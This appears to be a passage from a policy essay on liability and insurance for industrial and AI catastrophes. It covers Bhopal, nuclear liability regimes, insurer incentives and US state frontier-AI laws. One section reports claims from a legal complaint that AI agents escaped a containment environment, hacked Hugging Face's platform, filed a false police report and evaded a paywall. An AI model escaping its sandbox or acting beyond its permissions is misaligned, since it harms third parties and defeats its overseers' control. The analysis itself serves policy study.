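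For three decades, relief for a death was Rs 25,000, Outlook Money reports, and insurers had to cover no more than Rs 50 million per accident. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Public Liability Insurance (Amendment) Rules, 2024* raised the relief to Rs 500,000 (about $6,000) and the limit on a policy to Rs 2.5 billion per accident (about $29 million). Relief for damaged private property can reach Rs 5 million, ten times the sum for a death.

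Even the new limit would be too low for another Bhopal. Relief of Rs 500,000 for each of the 5,479 deaths counted by 2022 would cost Rs 274 crore, more than the largest permitted policy. Relief of up to Rs 25,000 for each of the 527,727 minor injuries could cost another Rs 1,319 crore. The Relief Fund held Rs 1,062 crore in March 2023, according to OrissaPOST.

The Fund has paid out almost nothing. In Rajya Sabha's *Compensation from ERF* (2024), the government told the upper house of Parliament that the Fund had released no money in the previous five years because nobody had made a claim. These figures exclude payments that insurers made directly under their policies. The styrene leak at Visakhapatnam happened during those five years, but victims had little reason to apply for Rs 25,000 because the state government gave the families of the dead Rs 1 crore each, 400 times as much. The Hindu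 reported that India's environmental court called the idle money "a travesty of justice".

*The Management of Environment Relief Fund*, a study by the Indian think tank Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, also found weak enforcement. The environment ministry had never penalised a company for breaking the insurance rules. Some insurers had sold policies to companies that handled no hazardous substances. One company had covered plants in several districts with a single Rs 15 crore policy.

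Vidhi's accounts also suggest why the law did little for safety. By the late 2010s, companies were paying about Rs 9 crore a year into the Fund through their insurers. The Act caps each company's contribution at its premium. If most companies contributed the maximum, insurers were collecting only about Rs 9 crore ($1.3 million) a year in premiums across India. An insurer that earns so little from a plant, and would lose so little if it leaked, will not send engineers to check the refrigeration.

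### The nuclear model

Nuclear power has a more ambitious system, because a reactor accident could cost more than any electricity company is worth. The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and international treaties followed in the 1960s. The usual model has these parts:

- **Strict liability.** The operator pays for nuclear damage whether or not it was careless.
- **Exclusive liability.** Victims can sue only the operator, even if the company that designed or built the reactor caused the accident.
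- **Limited liability.** The operator owes nothing above a fixed sum.
- **Compulsory cover.** The operator must have insurance or other guaranteed money up to a set amount, which is often the same sum.
- **One court.** Under the treaties, victims normally sue where the accident happened, and other member countries must generally enforce the judgment.

The last rule would have settled much of the argument over where to try Bhopal and how to collect an Indian judgment in New York. Exclusive liability also means that victims do not have to work out which company was to blame, and that insurers do not have to cover the same reactor several times.

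American law lets victims sue companies other than the operator, but the result is similar because the operator's insurance pays for whoever is liable. The first $500 million for each site comes from a pool of insurers, because no single insurer wants to bear the whole risk. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total for the 95 reactors. Owners do not pay into this second layer in advance.

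Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm. Insurers pay $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors split the other $9.5 billion equally per reactor, so the owner of the reactor that failed pays $100 million for it, 1% of the total. The victims are fully compensated, but the owner has little financial reason to prevent the accident in order to avoid damages. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5% would save it only $500,000 a year in damages on average. The risk of losing its reactor, inspections by regulators and insurers, and pressure from the other owners who would share the bill would give it much stronger reasons to be careful.

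That pressure took time to develop. Trout notes that Congress created the shared layer in 1975, but the operators set up an effective body to police one another only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. He infers that the prospect of paying only after another operator's accident is too remote to make competitors cooperate, and that premiums paid in advance work better.

Japan sets no limit on nuclear operators' liability, but it required them to hold insurance or other security of only 120 billion yen per site. The Fukushima accident of 2011 has cost the operator, TEPCO, more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, over eighty times that amount. TEPCO could not cover this itself, so the government kept the company in business and advanced much of the money, expecting the electricity industry to repay it over decades.

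### Did India's nuclear law drive suppliers away?

Governments often fear that tough liability will keep foreign companies out. India tested this in 2010, when its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act departed from the nuclear model. The Act made the operator, always a state-controlled company, strictly liable up to Rs 1,500 crore (about $320 million at the time), but let it recover its payment from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. Parliament passed the law less than three months after the Bhopal convictions of June 2010, when many Indians were angry that the American company behind the plant's design had never stood trial.

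American suppliers objected strongly. General Electric's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would not take the risk, and neither it nor Westinghouse built a reactor in India under the law. A French project at Jaitapur also stalled. But Russia's state nuclear company began building four more reactors at Kudankulam while the law was in force.

This is fair evidence that the law discouraged some private suppliers, but it does not show how much. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 over its American projects, and the price of French reactors was a serious obstacle at Jaitapur. The operator could claim from a supplier only what it had paid in compensation, which was small compared with the price of a large reactor. Indian insurers also formed a Rs 1,500 crore pool in 2015 that could cover such a claim. Suppliers may have worried more about a vaguely worded section that seemed to let victims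 sue them under other laws, with no clear limit on the amount. If so, a clearer law might have kept them liable for defects without driving them away.

In December 2025 Parliament replaced the 2010 law with the SHANTI Act, which also lets private companies run nuclear plants. Operators can no longer recover from a supplier merely because its equipment was defective. They can recover only if a contract provides for it, or from an individual who caused the damage deliberately. The limit on the operator's liability now varies with the size of the reactor, from Rs 100 crore to Rs 3,000 crore. Because the rupee had fallen so far, the top figure was worth about $330 million, almost the same in dollars as the old limit and less than UCC paid for Bhopal.

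If foreign suppliers now build in India, it will be hard to tell how much the change in liability contributed, because the market opened to private operators at the same time. The drawback of the change is easier to identify, since a foreign company whose bad design caused a reactor accident could leave the Indian operator and the Indian state to pay for all the damage, unless it had agreed otherwise.

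### What AI developers are insured for

Trout's 2025 article describes three kinds of policy that AI developers commonly hold. Professional liability cover for technology companies might pay if an AI agent wrote faulty code or gave a customer false information. General liability cover might pay if a model built into a physical product injured someone. Cyber insurance might pay, though less often, if a model made a data breach worse.

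Few of these policies mention AI, so insurers may owe money for a risk they never priced. They call this exposure "silent AI". Courts usually read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour, and brokers told researchers that they expected existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far. That coverage may not last, because Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has prepared exclusions for generative AI.

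Catastrophes are mostly uninsured already. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any one error. If a policy has a $5 million limit per claim and one mistake leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50 combined.

AI developers rarely publish their insurance limits. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover 3% of a $10 billion disaster. UCC's $200 million of cover was a larger share of India's claim.

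Standard American general liability policies often cover an injury in another country only if the victim sues in the United States or Canada, or the insurer agrees to a settlement. A developer that gets a case moved to India could therefore lose its insurance for that case, unless it had bought wider cover. This gives the developer a reason to be careful about asking an American court to dismiss the case, but victims who win in India may be able to collect only from the developer itself.

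### The $20 billion test

In a 2024 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout proposed applying the nuclear model to frontier AI. Developers would have strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents, and would have to carry insurance for it. At the time, he saw developers' inability to pay as the main problem for insurance to solve.

He tests that assumption in his 2025 article. The largest policies for airlines and nuclear operators are in the low billions of dollars, and companies that combine several policies get at most about $20 billion of cover. He treats $20 billion as the most that private insurers can cover and asks which developers could not pay that much themselves. Using figures from mid-2025, he finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, but start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. Anthropic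 and OpenAI might have been able to pay by raising money, if the disaster had not frightened off investors. OpenAI has grown since then, but it is still losing money.

He concludes, to his own surprise, that inability to pay is not the main distortion. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on the race for market share, on safety research that costs one company money but helps its rivals, and on founders who underestimate rare disasters. The first company to release a risky model may be the one that has misjudged the danger most.

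Trout chose the test's $20 billion figure because it is what insurers can offer, not as an estimate of the harm a model could do. The test therefore shows that insurance would add little to what the richest developers can pay, but not that they could pay for a catastrophe, since a developer that can pay $20 billion may still be unable to pay $200 billion.

### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. Take the earlier precaution that costs $20 million a year and halves the 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. A fully insured company pays a premium of about $100 million a year. If the insurer can verify the precaution, it can cut the premium to $50 million, and the company takes the precaution. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium stays the same and the precaution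 saves the company nothing. The insurer could instead make the company bear the first $4 billion of any loss, which would be just enough to justify spending $20 million a year on the precaution.

Trout reviews cases from many industries to find when insurers reduce harm overall. Insurers do best with large commercial clients, whose premiums justify the cost of inspection. They try harder to prevent harm when one loss could be enormous, because they cannot wait to learn from accidents. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, especially if they are mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders. An insurer with little competition is more likely to pay for safety research, since rivals cannot benefit from it.

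Liability rules also affect how insurers behave. When it is unclear who will be liable, an insurer may save more by helping its client avoid lawsuits than by preventing accidents. Trout cites work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff on insurers that hire lawyers to keep damaging findings out of court. He therefore prefers clear, strict liability, which leaves fewer legal defences to spend money on.

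Frontier AI meets some of these conditions, since there are few developers and the possible losses are huge. But Trout does not expect suitable insurance to develop on its own, because overconfident companies buy too little. He recommends a law requiring cover for catastrophes only. It would encourage the main developers to form a mutual insurer and forbid them to rely on captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Trout works for an AI insurer, so he has an interest in the idea, although the company did not fund the article.

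The nuclear model's rule of exclusive liability transfers badly to harm across borders. A nuclear operator is in the country where its reactor stands, so most victims have a local defendant. If only the AI developer were liable, victims would often have to pursue a defendant in California. They would also need the single-court rule, or a requirement that the insurer keep money in their country.

### Capital, prices and caps

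Insurers promise far more cover than they could pay out at once. Trout puts the capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and estimates that they have promised as much as $30 trillion to $45 trillion in cover. They can do this because houses in different states do not all burn down in the same year. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and one flaw could harm all of them at once. The mutual would also be exposed because it would have so few members. To raise $20 billion after a disaster, five developers would have to pay $4 billion each.

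Insurers also need to estimate how often losses happen, and frontier AI has not yet caused the kind of catastrophe they would cover. A fair premium for covering a $20 billion loss is $20 million if the yearly chance of the loss is 0.1%, and $400 million if it is 2%. An insurer that could not tell which was right would charge close to the higher figure, and a developer confident in its safety would refuse to pay. Insurers have priced terrorism and hurricanes by modelling how the damage would happen, without relying only on past claims. Trout finds that insurers can handle dangers they have identified but struggle with those nobody has thought of.

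A cap on liability makes the risk easier to insure, but it subsidizes the developer. If a model has a 0.1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year. With a $20 billion cap, the developer bears only $20 million of that, and victims or taxpayers bear the rest.

The subsidy mostly benefits rich developers. A start-up worth $2 billion could not pay more than that anyway, so a $20 billion cap takes nothing from its victims, and compulsory insurance up to the cap makes ten times as much available to them. Google could pay far more than $20 billion, so the same cap would deny its victims money they could otherwise have collected. A legislature could avoid this by requiring at least $20 billion of insurance without capping liability.

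For losses too large for private insurers, Trout has suggested that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium based on the risk they create. This would remove the subsidy if the premium accurately reflected that risk. But officials would have to estimate the chance of disasters even rarer than those private insurers find hard to price, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue that the chance was close to zero.

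## Evidence of changed conduct, and rules that act before harm

If liability deters, companies should take more care when they expect a disaster to cost them more. Researchers cannot observe what managers expect, so they have studied share prices after disasters, and accidents and pollution where liability rules changed.

### UCC's share price after the leak

An event study compares a company's share price after a piece of news with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) estimated how UCC's shares normally moved with the market, using data that began 250 trading days before the news. It then measured the gap between actual and expected returns on each day, from two trading days before the news reached the American papers on 4 December 1984 to twenty trading days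 after. It did the same for chemical companies that used similar compounds and for those that did not. The table gives the sums of these daily gaps.

| Up to | UCC | Companies using similar chemicals | Other chemical companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December | −6.5% | −0.8% | −1.1% |
| 7 December | −26.4% | −1.8% | −1.5% |
| 17 December | −34.5% | −2.0% | −1.5% |
| 3 January 1985 | −25.7% | +1.1% | +0.2% |

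The largest one-day fall, 13%, came on 6 December, the day before American lawyers filed the first suit. UCC had about 70 million shares, trading at roughly $49 before the leak, so a 26% loss came to around $900 million. That is more than three times the settlement's later cost to shareholders, about $270 million after insurance. A manager who had foreseen a $900 million loss would have paid up to $4.5 million a year to cut the yearly chance of it from 1% to 0.5%.

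Marcus, Bromiley and Goodman (1987), in *Preventing Corporate Crises*, found that UCC's shares began to rebound within 90 trading days, largely because the company had become cheap enough to attract a takeover. They doubted that the stock market reliably deters managers from risking disaster.

UCC's shares rose $2 to $31.125 on news of the settlement in February 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bhopal a Hard Lesson in Value of Safety Rules*. UCC had about 136 million shares by then, so the rise added about $270 million to its value. This figure is not adjusted for how the rest of the market moved that day, but the rise suggests that investors had feared a larger bill or a longer fight. Managers at other companies could likewise conclude that a disaster abroad would cost less than investors had feared.

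### What a share price can show

A fall in the share price after an accident reflects all the uninsured costs that investors expect from the accident. Damages are only one of these costs, along with fines, stricter regulation, higher insurance premiums and lost customers.

*How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value, or $306 million, over two days. Each death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of about $164 million. Courts do not normally award nearly that much for one death, so investors were probably reacting to what they learned from the accident about the rest of the company.

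A share price also reflects what investors learned after the accident, so it does not show what managers believed beforehand, and deterrence depends on those beliefs. UCC's shares would have fallen whether its managers had foreseen the cost and ignored it or had never thought about it.

The share prices of other chemical companies come closer to a test. If Bhopal had convinced investors that hazardous businesses now faced much larger costs, those prices should have fallen permanently. Kalra and colleagues found that they recovered fully within a month. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) found a significant fall across the industry. But even a lasting fall would be hard to attribute to expected lawsuits, because investors were also expecting new regulation.

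### Reforms in the chemical industry

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) in 1986. *What is EPCRA?*, a guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency, says that Bhopal triggered the concerns behind the law. Local governments have to plan for chemical emergencies. Companies have to report dangerous leaks immediately, tell local officials and fire departments which hazardous chemicals they hold, and report each year on their releases of more than 600 toxic chemicals. Publishing the yearly reports cost companies money without anyone having to win a lawsuit. When the government first published them in 1989, the companies' shares lost 1.2% on average over six days, according to research that Capelle-Blancard and Laguna cite.

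UCC's record after Bhopal is discouraging. In August 1985 its plant at Institute, West Virginia, leaked toxic gas. The Los Angeles Times credited American regulation for the safety equipment that contained the leak, and said that alert police had averted injuries. But EPA's *25 Years of EPCRA* records that a release in West Virginia shortly after Bhopal put 100 people in hospital. UCC had strong reasons to be careful that summer, and the neighbours at Institute could sue it in an American court. Later owners kept storing methyl isocyanate at the plant. An explosion there killed two workers in 2008, when Bayer owned it, and Bayer gave up the chemical only in 2011.

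India passed the Environment (Protection) Act in 1986, which let the central government set standards, inspect plants and close them. The next year Parliament amended the Factories Act to require hazardous factories to tell workers and neighbours about the dangers, and to make a company director responsible for breaches. These laws were not fully enforced. LG Polymers admitted in 2019 that it was running its Visakhapatnam plant without the required environmental clearance, and the plant was still running when its tank leaked a year later.

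The industry also reformed itself. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promise to follow codes on safety and pollution. Nash, who has studied such codes, attributes the American programme to the public's poor opinion of the industry.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) tested whether the promises reduced accidents, using records of 2,963 American plants from 1988 to 2001. It counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had more of these than other plants, 1.59 a year per hundred plants against 1.12, but companies with dangerous plants had more reason to join. To allow for this, the study used a feature of each company's pollution that made joining cheaper but should not have affected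 accidents, and estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%.

This result is encouraging but uncertain. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents. The estimate also implies that members would otherwise have had 4.3 accidents a year per hundred plants, almost four times the rate at non-members' plants.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. Until 2002 the programme did not require outside auditors to check that members kept their promises. In their work on accidents, the two economists suggest that companies reduced accidents but not pollution because fewer accidents lowered liability and insurance costs, while cutting pollution that was often unregulated required expensive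 equipment and brought little profit.

If they are right, liability helped a voluntary programme work but probably did not create it. The right-to-know law came five months after Keenan had sent the Bhopal victims' claims to India, and American companies adopted Responsible Care before UCC had paid the settlement. Executives may have feared a larger judgment, but they also faced an alarmed public and a Congress writing new rules.

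### Moving the hazard to a smaller company

Changes in liability law give better evidence than a single disaster, because researchers can compare companies that the change affected with companies that it did not. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) compared American states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up toxic sites with states that required proof of negligence. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. Alberini and Austin found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills once they accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. Without that adjustment, the rule seemed to have no effect.

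They also found signs that companies were leaving risky work to smaller firms with few assets to lose. In their best-known example, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees. The plant spread Kepone dust over its floor and discharged the chemical into the James River. The government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 by then and never paid.

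Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy. They studied diseases that appear many years after workers are exposed to a hazard, a delay that gives a company time to move the dangerous work elsewhere before anyone sues. Between 1967 and 1980, as liability rules became tougher, more small companies entered the risky sectors. Ringleb and Wiggins took this as evidence that large companies were shedding dangerous tasks. It is not conclusive, because tougher liability can also raise prices in a hazardous industry and so attract newcomers who are not trying to avoid paying damages. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* was also more cautious, concluding that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but that their number had "not necessarily grown" because of the states' rules.

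The strongest evidence concerns parent companies. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold some parents liable for cleaning up after their subsidiaries. The affected subsidiaries then released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution than others, mainly because they invested less in controlling it. So liability had been limiting these companies' pollution, and it did so less once their parents were better protected. The effect is probably similar when a parent is hard to hold liable because it is in another country, though nobody has measured that.

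### AI developers after lawsuits

The clearest safety changes after AI lawsuits concern teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, and the company announced new protections for minors at about the same time. A year later, with more suits pending, it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine sued it.

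Lawsuits were only part of the pressure. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children that September, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Still, the suits came first and gave the press and legislators specific cases to discuss.

Garcia's suit did not obviously make other developers more careful. OpenAI acted when it was sued itself, but the Raine family alleges that it had loosened ChatGPT's rules on conversations about suicide in February 2025, four months after Garcia sued another company over a teenager's death.

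These changes were also fairly cheap, and they dealt with a known fault that had injured customers in the developer's own country. They are therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would delay a valuable model because it might hurt strangers abroad.

### The agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment meant to contain them, reached the open internet and hacked the platform of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to use. OpenAI did not notice for days. This account comes from Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four advocacy groups filed against the leading developers that November.

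The complaint says that several developers were later reported to be investigating similar events, first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands. It lists cases in which agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got round a paywall to read vote counts in Georgia. These cases vary widely in seriousness, and the plaintiffs have an interest in making them look like one pattern.

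The order of events suggests that developers looked for incidents only after one had become public. OpenAI found the June break-in at the Australian portal only in August, after the Hugging Face incident had become public. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between 30 July and 9 September. Both companies could have searched their records earlier.

Damages gave the companies little reason to change their conduct, since most victims lost little beyond the cost of cleaning up. That may change, because a company would struggle to argue that another break-in was unforeseeable. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by an AI system as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

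### Does liability punish candour?

AI companies have been unusually open about the dangers of their products. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Sam Altman as predicting in 2015 that AI would probably end the world. VandeHei and Allen argue that this openness is good for safety but terrible in court, where product liability depends on what a company knew and could foresee. They expect companies' lawyers to push for blander statements. The technology chief of a large hedge fund told them that if an AI agent breached his firm's systems, he would call his general counsel first.

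In a negligence case, a sweeping public warning probably does a company less damage than a specific internal one. Victims have to show which precaution was missing. An engineer's memo reporting that a test environment is connected to the internet helps them do that, but a prediction about the end of the world does not. UCC's September 1984 survey was dangerous to the company because it warned specifically of a runaway reaction at its Institute plant.

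American courts generally don't let victims use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise leave the hazard in place. But there is no similar protection for a warning written before the accident.

Companies may avoid looking for hazards. In the earlier example, a fix costing $20 million a year halves the 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. If the developer never investigates, victims have a 30% chance of making it pay. If it investigates, finds a hazard and does nothing, its own files raise the victims' chance to 60%.

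| What the developer does | Expected damages per year | Cost of the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never investigates | $30 million | None | $30 million |
| Investigates, leaves the hazard | $60 million | None | $60 million |
| Investigates, fixes the hazard | $15 million | $20 million | $35 million |

Here ignorance is the cheapest choice, although the fix prevents $50 million of expected harm a year.

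The table assumes that a careful developer is as likely to lose in court as one that never looked for hazards. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue instead that records of careful work reduce a company's exposure. They cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said the same about nuclear operators. In the example, fixing the hazard becomes the cheapest choice if good records bring the chance of losing below 20%. That reduction is plausible under negligence but not under strict liability.

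Investors seem to reward openness to some extent. Blacconiere and Patten found that chemical companies that had disclosed more environmental information before Bhopal lost less market value after it. *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation* found some evidence of the same pattern when Congress strengthened its toxic clean-up law in 1986. Investors can read a disclosure as a sign of good management, but jurors may see it differently when it is shown to them alongside a photograph of the victim.

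The law can also require developers to investigate, which removes the cheapest option in the table. Leaving the hazard in place then costs $60 million and fixing it costs $35 million, so the developer fixes it even if a court gives it no credit for its records.

### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have taken this approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

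The last premise of the case for liability is that the people who run a company foresee the danger in time to act, and these laws mainly make that premise more likely to hold. Executives who must publish a framework have to consider risks before a release, and an auditor can tell them things that their staff might not. The laws also help victims show what a careful developer would have done. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts can use even voluntary standards to judge negligence, so a developer that ignores its own published framework gives the victims' lawyers an argument. Because the framework is public, lawyers in Mumbai can read it without asking an American court for documents.

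The penalties are small. A company would not spend $20 million a year on a precaution just to avoid a $1 million fine, the maximum for a violation in California or a first violation in New York. Victims cannot collect the fines.

California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian portal hurt nobody, so the duty to report them would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

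People abroad benefit when these laws lead a developer to make its model safer, because everyone uses the same model. They benefit much less from the reports. A developer that harms people in India must tell California officials, but the California law does not require anyone to tell the Indian government. Similarly, the right-to-know law of 1986 let Americans find out what their local chemical plant was storing, but did nothing for people living beside an American company's plant in another country.

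### The suit to stop frontier development

The four groups behind the November complaint want a California court to act before a catastrophe happens. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a judge to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They argue that the developers know they cannot reliably control their models, and that the models are already breaking the law.

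Liability's weakest assumption is that there will be enough money to pay for the harm, and an injunction would address that weakness. The complaint quotes an amended share prospectus in which Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Securities law also limits how far lawyers can tone down a company's warnings in the prospectus, because a company that sells shares must disclose its main risks. But in 1986 Keenan dismissed suits by shareholders who said UCC had hidden the dangers of the Bhopal plant, reasoning that they should have known that chemicals can be hazardous, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Union Carbide stockholders' suits rejected*.

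The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Under the Unfair Competition Law, they must have lost money or property themselves, although California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight the practice. They must also persuade a trial judge to halt an industry based on a forecast. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers urge caution about such suits.

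A judge has options short of a ban. When India's Supreme Court let Shriram's chlorine plant reopen, it required, among other conditions, that the company's chairman and managing director promise to pay compensation personally if escaping chlorine killed or injured anyone, though it softened this condition a few weeks later. A California judge could similarly allow development to continue under independent inspection. Personal liability would do more than a fine or a framework to make executives think about rare disasters.

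An injunction would protect people in Bhopal as much as people in San Francisco, since it would apply to the model before anyone used it. But it would bind only the five companies and those acting with them. If developers in other countries caught up, people abroad might face the same danger from a company that a California court could not reach.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

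Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme that would protect AI developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of models if they were certified as meeting a heightened standard of care. The government would license private bodies to certify them. Several certifiers would compete, because Ball thinks a single regulator would adapt too slowly. They would oversee whole companies instead of individual models, which change too often to be a good unit for regulation.

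Ball's proposal would make the premise about the standard of liability true, because a developer would know in advance what care the law expects. Experts would judge that care before an accident, instead of a jury judging it afterwards. The early record of Responsible Care suggests that such a scheme needs outside checks, since members broke their promises on pollution when nobody outside the industry checked. Ball's certifiers would do the checking, but developers could choose among them, so the government would have to stop certifiers from competing for business by being lenient. Ball says that the plan includes safeguards against this.

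The bargain also depends on the liability it replaces, because protection from lawsuits is worth less to a company that expects to pay less in damages. Suppose meeting the standard costs $20 million a year. A developer that expects to pay $30 million a year in damages over misuse will join. One that expects to pay only $5 million, because most of the victims would be abroad and unlikely to recover damages, has no financial reason to join.

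Ball's plan would leave victims of misuse worse off, because someone injured by a criminal using a certified developer's model might have nobody to sue except the criminal. If such a law had covered OpenAI before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the families could have lost their claims in California. Kierans and colleagues suggest a related exchange, in which a cap on liability encourages companies to accept certification, but the American nuclear law they use as a model guarantees victims money up to the cap.

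A Canadian or Indian court would not have to apply the American protection, so victims could still sue at home. To collect in California, though, they would need a court there to enforce a foreign judgment for conduct that American law shields from liability, and the developer would argue that enforcement would violate public policy.
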